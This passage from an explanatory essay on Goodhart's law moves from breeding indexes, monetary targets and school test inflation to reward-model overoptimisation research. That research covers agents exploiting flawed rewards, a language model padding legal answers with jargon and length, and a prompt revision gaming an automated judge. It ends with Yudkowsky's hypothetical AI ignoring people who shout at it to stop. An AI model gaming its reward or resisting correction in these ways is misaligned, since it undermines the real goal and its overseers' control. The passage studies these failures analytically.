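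The improvement is very large for so few generations, but the experiment had no unselected hens in group cages to show how much mortality would have changed without selection. Muir's control was an unselected line, so the experiment also did not directly compare group selection with selection of individual birds. The review describes direct comparisons in other species. Selecting groups of flour beetles raised or lowered their population size as intended, while selecting individual beetles did not work. Leaf area in the small plant *Arabidopsis* responded only to group selection.

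Muir measured the outcome for the whole cage, which included the harm that birds did to each other, so he did not have to identify or measure bullying, crowding or any other harmful behaviour. This remedy differs from adding another item to the list of things measured, and it works where the omitted effects fall inside the group that the breeder measures.

### Adding the missing feature

In the school example, adding science to the proxy can prevent net harm even if its weight is well below the correct one. Let the proxy be √a + w√b, where w is the weight on science and the correct weight is 1. Full optimisation then leads to a = 100/(1 + w²) hours of reading. With w = 1/2, the school ends with 80 hours of reading and a goal value of 13.4, which is still higher than at the start. The same is true for any weight between a third and 1.

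The form of the proxy matters more than the exact weight. With a + 0.9b, science gets almost as much weight as reading, but an hour of reading always scores higher than an hour of science, so full optimisation still gives all 100 hours to reading. Raising the weight on science to 1.1 moves all 100 hours to science. A proxy without diminishing returns needs new weights as circumstances change, or a limit on how far the search can go.

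When many features compete, adding one to the proxy may move the harm to another. Suppose the 100 hours cover ten subjects, each worth the square root of its hours. Splitting the hours evenly gives a goal value of 31.6. Optimising a proxy that correctly counts only five subjects gives 22.4, and optimising one that counts nine gives 30. In this example, each subject added to the proxy reduces the damage.

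But if the goal is the product of the hours, every subject is essential, and leaving even one out of the measure eventually reduces the goal to zero. Counting nine subjects out of ten then ends no better than counting five. Much of the disagreement about incomplete measures is about whether the omitted features are replaceable, like the subjects in the sum, or essential, like the builder's care.

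The new measure can also be a proxy with errors of its own. The daughter pregnancy rate depends on how soon a cow becomes pregnant. According to *Targeted use of automated estrus detection and strategies to improve fertility outcomes*, this may happen sooner because she starts ovulating earlier after calving, needs fewer inseminations, or shows stronger signs of being in heat, so that farm workers notice her earlier. The last advantage may be worth little on a farm that inseminates its cows on a schedule.

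The dairy index has kept growing. By 2025 it combined 12 individual traits with five composite subindexes, according to CDCB's *Introducing Net Merit 2025*, and it now includes feed efficiency. Each addition leaves less weight for the other traits, and USDA (2021) reported lower emphasis on fertility after adding new ones. Fertility has lost little weight so far. Ag Proud gives a weight of 5% for the daughter pregnancy rate and a combined 1.7% for two related measures, which together nearly match the original 7%.

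Genetic diversity may be the next to decline. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* compared French cattle before and after genomic selection began. In Holsteins, yearly progress on the overall breeding index rose by a third, while the yearly increase in inbreeding, calculated from pedigrees, rose from about 0.09 to 0.49 percentage points. Inbreeding can expose harmful genes and leaves breeders with less variety to select from later, so it could eventually undo some of the progress.

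In Montbéliarde cattle, however, progress on the index rose by half with no clear change in the rate of inbreeding.

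## When people respond to the measure

Unlike cattle bred using an index, people can change their behaviour to suit a measure. The oldest explanation of Goodhart's law is that people act differently once a measure affects what happens to them. The measure can then become less reliable over time even if nobody selects on it any harder, and the behaviour that spoils it may be ordinary.

### British money after 1971

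Goodhart made his 1975 remark while working at the Bank of England. The Bank's economists had equations that predicted how much money people and companies would hold, given incomes, prices and interest rates. If the equations were right, the Bank could change interest rates to steer M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing bank deposits. *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s* (Needham, 2011) quotes the Bank's view in March 1972 that such equations were accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy".

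By then the Bank had changed the system that the equations described. In September 1971 it dropped its ceilings on lending, and the big banks gave up their agreement on interest rates. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche fitted equations to data from before the reform and used them to predict the next ten quarters. M3 grew significantly faster than predicted in eight of them. For M1, a narrower measure made up mainly of cash and current accounts, only two of the ten errors were significant.

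Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, explains that the equations had missed the effect of the gap between the interest rates on loans and deposits. This gap never changed under the old agreement, so past data could not show what would happen if it did. After the reform, banks competing for customers raised deposit rates and held lending rates down. A company with both a deposit and an unused overdraft then had less reason to pay its bills from the deposit, so loans and deposits both grew. At times deposit rates were higher than lending rates, and companies could profit by borrowing money and depositing it.

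M3 grew at an annual rate of almost 30% over six months in 1973. Goodhart thinks that much of this growth was artificial and meant little for the real economy. One of the Bank's main controls, requiring banks to place extra deposits with it, made the problem worse. It was meant to leave them short of funds, but it narrowed the gap between the two rates further.

This history fits the law less neatly than people often assume. Nobody paid the banks to raise M3, and Needham dates Britain's public targets for M3 to 1976, a year after Goodhart's remark. *Goodhart's law* says the breakdowns were most extreme for the measures central banks had chosen as targets, and M3 was already the Bank's official index. But M3 also contained the interest-bearing deposits that the reform directly affected, so the contrast with M1 cannot show whether M3 failed because the Bank was watching it or because the rules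 for banks had changed. Goodhart had recommended M1 before the reform because he expected M3 to mislead.

The underlying regularity may not have collapsed. Hacche explained M3 better by adding the interest rate on certificates of deposit, a kind of large deposit that banks had begun to compete for. In *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, Taylor included the interest rate on new high-interest chequing accounts and found no sign that the 1971 reform had made the relationship unstable. On this view, people followed much the same rule before and after 1971, but the old data showed only part of it.

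### The Lucas critique and Campbell's law

The economist Robert Lucas argued more generally in 1976 that an equation fitted under one policy describes how people behaved given what they expected from that policy. If the policy changes, their expectations and behaviour change too.

Suppose households usually spend 90p of each extra pound they earn, because most pay rises last. A government that gives every household £100 might therefore expect £90 of spending. But households that know the payment will not be repeated may spend only £30 and save the rest. The forecast would then be wrong even though no household had cheated or tried to influence a measure.

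Goodhart considers his law somewhat broader than the Lucas critique because the authorities may also respond to their own target. After announcing a target, they want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation by others.

Campbell's law comes from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes. He argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant), and that the indicator will also distort the process it is supposed to monitor.

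Pressure to improve a measure can corrupt the measure and also harm the work it is meant to track. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught them the answers to questions on the final test, which made the scores worthless as evidence of learning. Some American police departments were under pressure to solve a higher proportion of crimes, and a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some he had probably not committed. These confessions distorted the statistic and also harmed justice, since the burglars who confessed to the most crimes got the most lenient treatment. Campbell took such cases seriously but acknowledged that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

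### Acting on a symptom, or being gamed

Manheim and Garrabrant call a failure causal if the person using the measure breaks its link with the goal, and adversarial if someone with different aims does. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) gives a classroom example of both. Pupils who sit near the front usually get better grades. A causal failure occurs if a teacher moves the weakest pupils to the front, where the link will probably disappear because a front seat is largely a sign of motivation. An adversarial failure occurs if the teacher instead awards part of the grade for sitting near the front, because pupils will compete for the seats and grades will measure their learning less well.

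A college that admitted pupils from the front row would still get motivated pupils, as long as nobody knew about the rule, so selection alone would not cause the first problem. The teacher's mistake was to change where pupils sat, which was only a symptom of motivation, and expect them to become more motivated.

A causal failure often just wastes effort, since moving a pupil forward is unlikely to make them learn less, but an adversarial failure can leave things worse than before. In the story behind the term "cobra effect", which Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed", the British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and India ended up with more of them. People who benefit from breaking the link between the measure and the goal also have a reason to look for another way to do it when the authorities block the first.

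People can game a measure without falsifying anything. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, another party knows which measure the chooser will use and filters the options before the chooser sees them. For example, a supplier who knows that a buyer ranks products by a particular test could offer only products that are both profitable for the supplier and overrated by the test. The buyer then picks the highest-scoring products as usual, but ends up serving the supplier's interests.

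### How much of Kentucky's gain was real?

School testing provides better evidence than these stories, because two tests can measure the same pupils' knowledge when only one carries rewards. Kentucky introduced a state test called KIRIS in 1992 and used the results to reward or penalise schools. Samples of its pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no consequences for their schools. Schools therefore had a much stronger reason to prepare pupils for KIRIS than for NAEP.

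RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* compared score gains on KIRIS and NAEP. In fourth-grade reading, KIRIS scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, enough to lift an average pupil above roughly 77% of the original group. NAEP reading scores did not rise over the same period. Mathematics scores rose on both tests between 1992 and 1996, but the KIRIS gains were about four times as large.

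By this comparison, about a quarter of the gain in mathematics was real, and none of the early gain in reading was. The estimate is rough. If KIRIS covered worthwhile material that NAEP left out, pupils may have learned more than NAEP measured. But NAEP mathematics scores were rising across the country, so Kentucky's rewards may not have caused even that quarter.

Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores on the NAEP later rose, between 1994 and 1998. The gains were in doubt because the test had excluded some pupils with disabilities. A researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken the state's own reading test, and concluded that the gains were as large as first reported.

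Texas showed a similar gap. RAND researchers had given their own tests in a few Texas schools and noticed that the results had an odd relationship with scores on TAAS, the state test that schools had to do well on. RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* then compared results for the whole state and found that gains on TAAS were several times as large as gains on NAEP.

This is strong evidence that rewards can inflate a measure, but not that the outcome it was meant to track got worse. In Kentucky, learning in the tested subjects seems to have held steady or improved. Pupils may have learned less in subjects that neither test covered, as the multitask model would predict, but these comparisons cannot show whether they did.

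### When everyone games the measure

Inflated scores do not necessarily lead to worse choices. Suppose a firm uses a test that measures ability exactly and hires the top tenth of applicants, whose ability is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then some applicants start taking a coaching course that adds 2 points to their scores without improving their ability. Strong and weak applicants are equally likely to take it.

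| Applicants coached | Average ability of those hired |
|---|---|
| None | 1.76 |
| 5% | 1.43 |
| 20% | 1.10 |
| 50% | 1.42 |
| All | 1.76 |

The firm's standards never change, but its hires get worse as coaching spreads, then recover. The harm arises because some applicants have taken the course and others haven't. Once everyone has taken it, the ranking is the same as before, although every applicant has paid for the course.

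Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, analyse the case where everyone can manipulate the measure equally well. A statistician fits a prediction formula, such as one for scoring borrowers, to honest data and publishes it. Future applicants then alter their data to raise their scores, as far as the gain justifies the effort or expense.

Suppose each unit of an input adds β to the score, and changing the input by an amount a costs the applicant c·a²/2. An applicant gains most by choosing a = β/c, which raises the score by β²/c and costs β²/(2c). With β = 2 and c = 4, everyone changes the input by half a unit and gains one point at a cost of 0.5.

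The statistician can correct for this by subtracting one point from every score, which makes the predictions as accurate as they were on honest data. But applicants still have to manipulate their scores and lose the 0.5, because anyone who stopped would now score a point too low. Hennessy and Goodhart describe this as an inefficient equilibrium, in which people keep up a manipulation that gains them nothing.

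The right correction depends on how hard it is for people to change the measured value. If the difficulty depends on the size of the change relative to the true value, people with larger true values make larger changes, and the statistician has to reduce β itself. With the same numbers, β falls from 2 to about 1.46. This follows the usual answer to the Lucas critique, which is to model what people want and work out how they will respond before setting the policy.

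Penalised regression, a common machine-learning method that keeps coefficients small, also reduces the incentive to manipulate. But statisticians who care only about accuracy will choose too weak a penalty, because they don't bear the burden that manipulation places on applicants.

All these corrections assume that the statistician knows the costs, and the exact ones also assume that the costs are the same for everyone. Hennessy and Goodhart cite related work by Frankel and Kartik in which people differ and no correction removes the error completely. The firm in the coaching example has the same problem. It could subtract 2 points from each coached applicant's score only if it knew who had been coached.

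### A recommender that changes its users' tastes

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose users respond to it without trying to game it. Each piece of content is a number, and a user is most satisfied when that number is close to their current taste. The system asks whether the user would prefer a higher or lower number and adjusts the next recommendation accordingly. But the user's taste is an average of a fixed preference, 0.2, and everything they have seen, so each recommendation also shifts the taste that the system is meant to match.

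The proxy and the goal are both the user's total satisfaction over 100 rounds. They differ only in how firmly the user holds to the fixed preference. The proxy gives that preference as much weight as 50 pieces of content, but its true weight is five, so the designers have underestimated how quickly exposure changes tastes.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 candidate systems, which differed only in how far they adjusted after each answer. The correlation between proxy and goal was 0.8. The candidate with the highest proxy value, 61,099, scored 986 on the goal, less than 2% of the best candidate's score of 56,539.

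The size of that gap depends heavily on the scoring formula. Satisfaction in each round is 1/(0.00001 + d²), where d is the distance between the content and the user's taste. A perfect match scores 100,000, a miss of 0.01 about 9,000 and a miss of 0.1 only about 100. A few near-perfect matches therefore make up most of the total, and a small error about the user's taste can lose almost all of it. A formula that penalised small misses less might have produced a much smaller gap.

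The simulation also compares the chosen system with the best one rather than with one picked at random, so it doesn't establish that selection did net harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the simulation is not compelling evidence about real systems and that the error appears to be heavy-tailed. The result is best read as a causal failure combined with an extreme search. The system changes the tastes it is meant to satisfy, and picking the top candidate out of 100,000 finds one that benefits from the designers' mistake.

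### Telling the explanations apart

If noise, heavy tails or unfamiliar extremes cause the harm, the same cutoff applied to the same kind of options should give the same average result every year. If people are responding to the measure, results can get worse while the cutoff stays fixed, as they did for the firm when coaching began to spread. The firm could check for this by applying its current cutoff to applicants from before the course existed. If those applicants turned out well and recent ones with equal scores did not, a stricter search cannot be the reason.

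People's responses to a measure can also affect ordinary options, whereas explanations based on extreme values predict trouble mainly among the highest-scoring ones. Kentucky's gains were averages for the whole state, not for a few schools picked for their high scores, and chance errors largely cancel out over so many pupils. Neither noise nor rare options can therefore easily explain why scores rose so much more on one test than on the other.

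Another way to distinguish gaming from noise is to remove the rewards. Scores on a test with no consequences are still noisy, but people no longer have a reason to game them. Unfamiliar questions on the same material also help, because pupils who have learned the subject should do about as well on them, while those who have practised particular questions should do worse.

Keeping the measure secret can help distinguish gaming from causal failure. Pupils can't compete for front seats if they don't know that seats count towards their grade. But moving a weak pupil to the front doesn't make them more motivated, whether or not they know why the teacher did it.

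None of these checks is conclusive alone. Other conditions change over time, as they did in Britain with the 1973 oil shock, so interpreting a fall in quality at a fixed cutoff also requires a comparison with people who faced no such reward. The causes can also combine. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that people pursuing a reward may produce the extreme options on which a measure fails, so a rare option can become common once it is rewarded.

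## How often real outcomes fall in experiments

Researchers disagree about whether optimising a proxy normally makes real outcomes rise and then fall, or whether this is only one of several possible results. RLHF Book calls the rise and fall the "recurring shape" of training on human feedback. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* goes further, describing the exploitation of whatever a reward score leaves out as the "inevitable consequence" of optimising that score. The score leaves things out because it compresses the many things people want into one number.

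Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, objects that compression alone proves nothing, because a single score can still rank the options correctly, for example if it overstates them all by the same amount.

The best evidence comes from experiments that measure the proxy and the goal together as the pressure grows. Most of them use language models.

### Human judgements of summaries

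In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. Paid labellers compared pairs of summaries, and the team trained a reward model to predict the labellers' choices. The team then used reinforcement learning to train a summariser to score well on the reward model, and varied the optimisation pressure by changing the size of the KL divergence penalty.

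Under light optimisation, labellers liked the summaries better than before. Under stronger optimisation, their approval fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions, and the summaries eventually got worse. In the end, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

The team also used best-of-n with up to 2,048 summaries, choosing either by a reward model or by ROUGE, a standard score for how much a summary's wording overlaps with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, under ROUGE, which was the worse proxy. ROUGE agreed with the labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from a model without human-feedback training, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the improved model.

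Overoptimisation did not make the method useless. With moderate pressure, a model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote summaries that labellers preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time. A model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, managed 43%. (The falling curve came from an earlier version of the reward model, so it does not show where the final version would have turned.)

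### Agents with more capability

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens when the proxy stays the same but the agent becomes more capable. They built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: directing traffic, managing a pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. Their main measure of capability was the size of the agent's neural network, which they increased by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

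For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as agents grew larger. In four of those cases the drop was sudden, because the larger agents found a different strategy. In one traffic simulation, small networks merged a car onto the motorway by slowing the other cars slightly, and only large networks blocked the ramp, as also happened in the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues. In most cases, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated even among the trained agents' outcomes.

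For the other four proxies, larger agents did no worse on the true reward. One Atari proxy rewarded the agent for keeping its plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger agents steered better, survived longer and earned more points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards improved.

The count of five out of nine depends on the kind of optimisation pressure, so it isn't reliable even for these tasks. One of the four proxies that caused no drop as networks grew was an Atari proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. But when the team trained an agent on such a proxy for longer, the true reward rose and then fell.

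The count also depends on how one defines the goal. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger agents reduced the risk but used more insulin, which raised the cost. A patient who can barely afford insulin might call that a failure, but many others would call it an improvement.

### Gao's two curves

Gao and colleagues measured the pattern precisely enough to predict it. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They trained each proxy on up to 90,000 pairs of answers, each labelled with the gold model's preferred answer. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and recorded the gold reward.

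They measured pressure by d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence. If R is the gain in gold reward over the starting model, the results fitted

- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

In both formulas, α sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first and β sets how strongly the proxy's flaws reduce it. Both values depend on the proxy and the method.

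The best-of-n curve is a parabola in d. Its slope is α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. The gain falls back to zero at twice that distance, d = α/β. Because KL is the square of d, reaching this point takes four times as many nats as reaching the peak.

With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Draws (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
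|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

This fall is barely noticeable at 1,000 draws, and most of the gain remains even at 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, then ran a test with 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is much stronger evidence for it than a good fit to data they already had.

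The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and then falls more gently. It returns to zero at e times the distance of the peak, which is about 7.4 times as many nats. The formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

Both formulas also imply that the gold reward eventually falls without limit. That can't be true of a language model with a maximum answer length, because it has a finite number of possible answers and its average reward can't be lower than the reward for the worst of them. The formulas describe the range that the team tested and perhaps some way beyond it.

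### What moved the peak

Larger reward models were safer to optimise. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same across reward model sizes, while β fell steadily as size increased. For example, if α is 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from about 7 nats to about 20 and raises its height by about a third.

More data also raised gold rewards and reduced overoptimisation, once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially.

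When the language model being trained had 6 billion parameters rather than 1.2 billion, it gained less, because it was better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The similar peaks seem to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that larger agents exploit a proxy more. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and they warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

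Gao and colleagues rule out normally distributed noise as the cause of the fall. They favour the extremal explanation, in which optimised answers become unlike the ones the reward model learned from, but their experiment did not test this separately.

### Training without a reward model

A newer family of methods has no separate reward model to exploit. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the language model itself to make it more likely to write the answers people preferred and less likely to write the ones they rejected. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two similar methods on the Reddit summaries. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven settings for how far each could move from its starting point. They then used GPT-4 to judge how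 often the models' summaries beat the human-written ones.

With all three methods, the models' win rate rose and then fell as they moved further from where they started. Models with more freedom to move often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, then got worse. Rafailov and colleagues found similar trends with another language model and another dataset.

This is good evidence that the fall can happen without a separate reward model. The preference data are still limited, and a language model can learn misleading patterns directly from them, such as a preference for long answers. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the fall, so length was not the only problem.

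The fall varied in severity. The smallest model began to get worse almost at once. The largest model showed little or no overoptimisation with IPO, one of the three methods. DPO always rewards widening the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, while IPO aims for a fixed gap and penalises exceeding it. This probably explains why IPO moved the models less far from their starting point. The largest model might still have declined if IPO had moved it further.

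Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but so did Gao's formula for best-of-n, a parabola in d. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve but don't determine its exact formula.

### How much does more data help?

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the peak, but the increase didn't follow a simple rule. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for such a rule using newer and much larger models.

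Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They collected 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, arranged them into 300,000 pairs and had the gold model pick the better answer in each pair. They then trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. To test a proxy, they took 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, applied best-of-n for many values of n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

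This highest gain grew roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a √log M fit accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a √M fit and 57.1% for a fit proportional to M.

The returns on data therefore diminish very quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M from 2.5 to 3.6. If the same rule still held, raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

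The exact rule is less certain than the first figure suggests, because growth in proportion to log M, without the square root, fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, at 99.0%. Under that rule, the next equal gain would take 150 million comparisons instead of 1.2 billion. For the two larger proxies, the square root fitted significantly better, at least when the gold model's choices had no random errors.

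The gain still grew in much the same way when the team added random errors that reversed about a third of the choices, and when they replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the sampled answers that imitates ideal reinforcement learning.

### Two ceilings on the gain

Aouad and colleagues derived their rule from a simple model. Suppose the gold rewards of possible answers are independent and normal with a standard deviation of σ, and a random fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. A chooser who has M comparisons and moves at most K nats from the base distribution can then gain at most

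σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The formula contains two ceilings, and the lower one applies.

Optimisation pressure sets the first ceiling. Moving a distribution by K nats can raise the average of a normal quantity by at most σ√(2K), even with a perfect proxy. The earlier limit of 0.07 for a change of 0.003 nats is an example. Best-of-n with 8,192 draws uses about 8 nats, so its ceiling is about 4σ. Perfect selection would come close, since the best of 8,192 normal draws is about 3.8σ above average.

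The second ceiling comes from the data. M comparisons include at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of them are relevant to the prompt. The chooser knows nothing about any other answer, so the data can at most help it find the best of those 2pM. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows. Doubling this ceiling requires raising 1 + 2pM to its fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million.

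Once K exceeds the logarithm in the formula, further pressure cannot raise the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

The gold reward need not fall after that point. An ideal chooser in this model would rate each answer by its expected gold reward given all the comparisons, as in Bayesian shrinkage. More freedom to optimise such a rating can never lower the expected gold reward, which would level off. Limited data therefore explain why the gain stops, but explaining a fall also requires assuming that the reward model's estimates are overconfident for answers on which it has little data.

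The main experiment does not show which of these happens, because it measures the height of the peak but not the drop after it. Even a curve still rising at 8,192 draws would have a highest point in the tested range.

The model is also much simpler than real language. It treats the quality of each answer as independent, while a real reward model applies what it learns from one answer to similar ones. The fraction p only roughly accounts for this. Gold rewards weren't quite normally distributed either. For four prompts that the team examined, the distributions all had a longer tail on the low side. The rule still fits, which is encouraging, but it could fit for reasons other than those in the proof.

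### A fall without an early gain

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, but not correctness. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% (chance level) to 7.2%.

Accuracy began to fall early in the 476 training steps. On a smaller set of 84 questions, it was 50% after 15 steps, 44% after 30 and 33% after 45. With so few questions, the first drop could easily be chance, but the full 17-point fall is harder to attribute to chance. By step 45 the model had moved only about 0.007 nats from its starting point, far less than choosing the better of two draws would move it.

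The lack of an early gain is unsurprising. Mild selection helps when the proxy is informative about the goal, but this proxy's correlation with correctness stayed close to zero during training. The experiment shows that a bad enough proxy can do harm from the beginning, but it provides little evidence about proxies that people have chosen because they work.

Most of the lost accuracy came from missing answers. The model was supposed to finish with "Yes" or "No" in a set format, and the share of responses that did so fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, and because the proxy rewarded length, the model learned to use the full limit, often leaving no room for the final line. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that this cutoff may account for part or all of the collapse, and that they trained only one model. The trained model got 65.7% of the roughly 35 questions it answered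 right, compared with 55.6% before training, but this is too few answers to show an improvement.

The severity of the outcome depends on how missing answers are scored. Accuracy counts a missing answer as wrong. Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a score that gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The reported rates imply that this score fell only from 0.10 to about 0.04 on the 320 questions. This milder figure may be at least as accurate, because a client who acts on wrong legal advice may be worse off than one who gets no advice.

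### A higher score with no change in the goal

Optimisation can also leave the real outcome unchanged. Wahi describes a production system that looked for defects and explained its findings, with an automated judge scoring the explanations. One revision of the system's prompt raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the share of reported defects that were real did not change.

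This is a single revision, so it can't show what a longer search would have done. It does show a problem that is easy to overlook, because the pass rate looked like a great success and the real outcome didn't fall.

Theory also allows real outcomes to follow more than one pattern as optimisation increases. In an analysis of best-of-n that Wahi summarises, Khalaf and colleagues derived four: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery.

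### Is the gold reward good enough?

Most of these experiments replace the goal with a second model's score, which can be wrong. Gao and colleagues, who call this second model the gold model, print the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, the selected answer was "A sponge", which is correct and scored 0.48. With 30,000 draws, a long-winded description of a pothole replaced the correct answer, and the gold model's score rose to 0.55.

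One riddle shows how a gold model can miss a failure that a person would notice at once, though it doesn't discredit averages over many questions. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models may resemble each other. If the proxy and the gold model both overrate the same bad answers, the gold reward will keep rising while the real quality falls, and the experiments will understate the problem.

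Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by using a gold model from a different family from their proxies, though models from different companies can still share mistakes. A gold model can also make a fall look worse than it is by underrating unusual answers that people would like.

The early result of Stiennon and colleagues is especially valuable because it relies on human judges, who avoid some of these problems. But human judgements are also only a proxy for the goal. Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and adjusting for length lowered the trained models' win rate by about five percentage points.

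### Limited ranges and selected cases

The largest best-of-n tests here stop at about 8 and 10 nats. This limit hardly matters to people who use best-of-n, because each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many draws and few would use more than the researchers did. Reinforcement learning can go much further. One summariser trained by Stiennon and colleagues reached 250 nats, which would take best-of-n about 10^109 draws. So a best-of-n experiment in which real outcomes don't fall is weak evidence about long training runs, even allowing for how poorly nats compare across methods.

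The choice of cases also strongly affects how often researchers see a fall. Karwowski and colleagues used random rewards and saw falls in 19.3% of cases, though their paper says a fall happens "with high probability". Pan and colleagues used deliberately flawed proxies and saw falls in five cases out of nine. Laidlaw and colleagues mostly reused known failures and saw falls in all five of their cases. Researchers who study overoptimisation have little reason to write about a proxy that worked, so the published cases probably exaggerate how common falls are.

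The experiments with learned preferences are less open to this objection. Gao et al. and Rafailov et al. used standard training on comparisons, with no planted flaw, and systematically varied model size and optimisation pressure. In both studies, real outcomes typically fell once the pressure was strong enough. It is therefore reasonable to expect a fall when a developer optimises hard against a fixed set of preference data, especially with a small model or few comparisons. These results are much weaker evidence about test scores, breeding indexes and other measures not learned from comparisons.

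## Whether stronger search must end in harm

In the experiments so far, the optimisation pressure was limited. Yudkowsky worries more about AI systems that keep getting better at searching. He expects a powerful enough system to find almost any error in its goal, however small. His critics reply that small errors may do little damage, that capable systems need not search so single-mindedly, and that people replace measures that fail.

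### Yudkowsky's argument

A stronger optimiser considers more options, so it has more chances to find one that the proxy overrates. It can also exploit flaws that a weaker one could not, such as a loophole that takes a very long plan to reach. Yudkowsky compares the problem to rocket engineering, where enormous pressures break things that hold up well elsewhere.

One response is to have the AI treat its proxy as an estimate of what people want and improve it through learning, but someone still has to define what the AI is estimating. Yudkowsky therefore distinguishes the AI's current estimate, U, from the formal target its designers wrote down, T, and from what people really want, V. Learning brings U closer to T but does not correct errors in T, and the AI's search will favour options that T overrates.

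Designers could also make the AI cautious, so that it avoids options whose value it is very unsure about. This protects people only if the AI is unsure about the options for which T is wrong. The AI's uncertainty is itself a proxy for danger, and a wide search will tend to find options about which the AI is confident but mistaken.

In Yudkowsky's example, the designers give an AI a target, T, that defines human values by reference to human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats what people do and say as evidence about T, so it listens if someone warns it that killing the cat would be bad. Later it scans a brain in complete detail and works out that T requires giving everyone heroin, because that is what brains want most. People shout at it to stop, but it learns nothing new about T from the shouting. The definition was wrong from the beginning, and people were safe only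 because the AI didn't yet know enough about brains to work out what T required.

Making the uncertainty permanent doesn't solve this. If nothing can reduce the AI's uncertainty about T, shouting can't change its mind. If the AI is cautious enough never to underestimate a danger, it may never act. Its designers would then be tempted to switch off the caution in cases that seem safe, and the search would exploit any flaw in their definition of "safe". Yudkowsky expects the search to also exploit any flaw in rules that limit how hard the AI optimises.

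This is a good argument that stronger optimisers find more errors, but a weaker one that they do more harm. In the normal model, a wider search finds both larger errors and better options. Harm also requires the highest-scoring options to be bad, as they are in the smiles example. The heroin story assumes such an option exists, but Yudkowsky does not show that most targets people might write down would have one.

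### How much information does a safe objective need?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to fill this gap with a proof. They study objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. In their model, the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and the designer fixes a proxy reward in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

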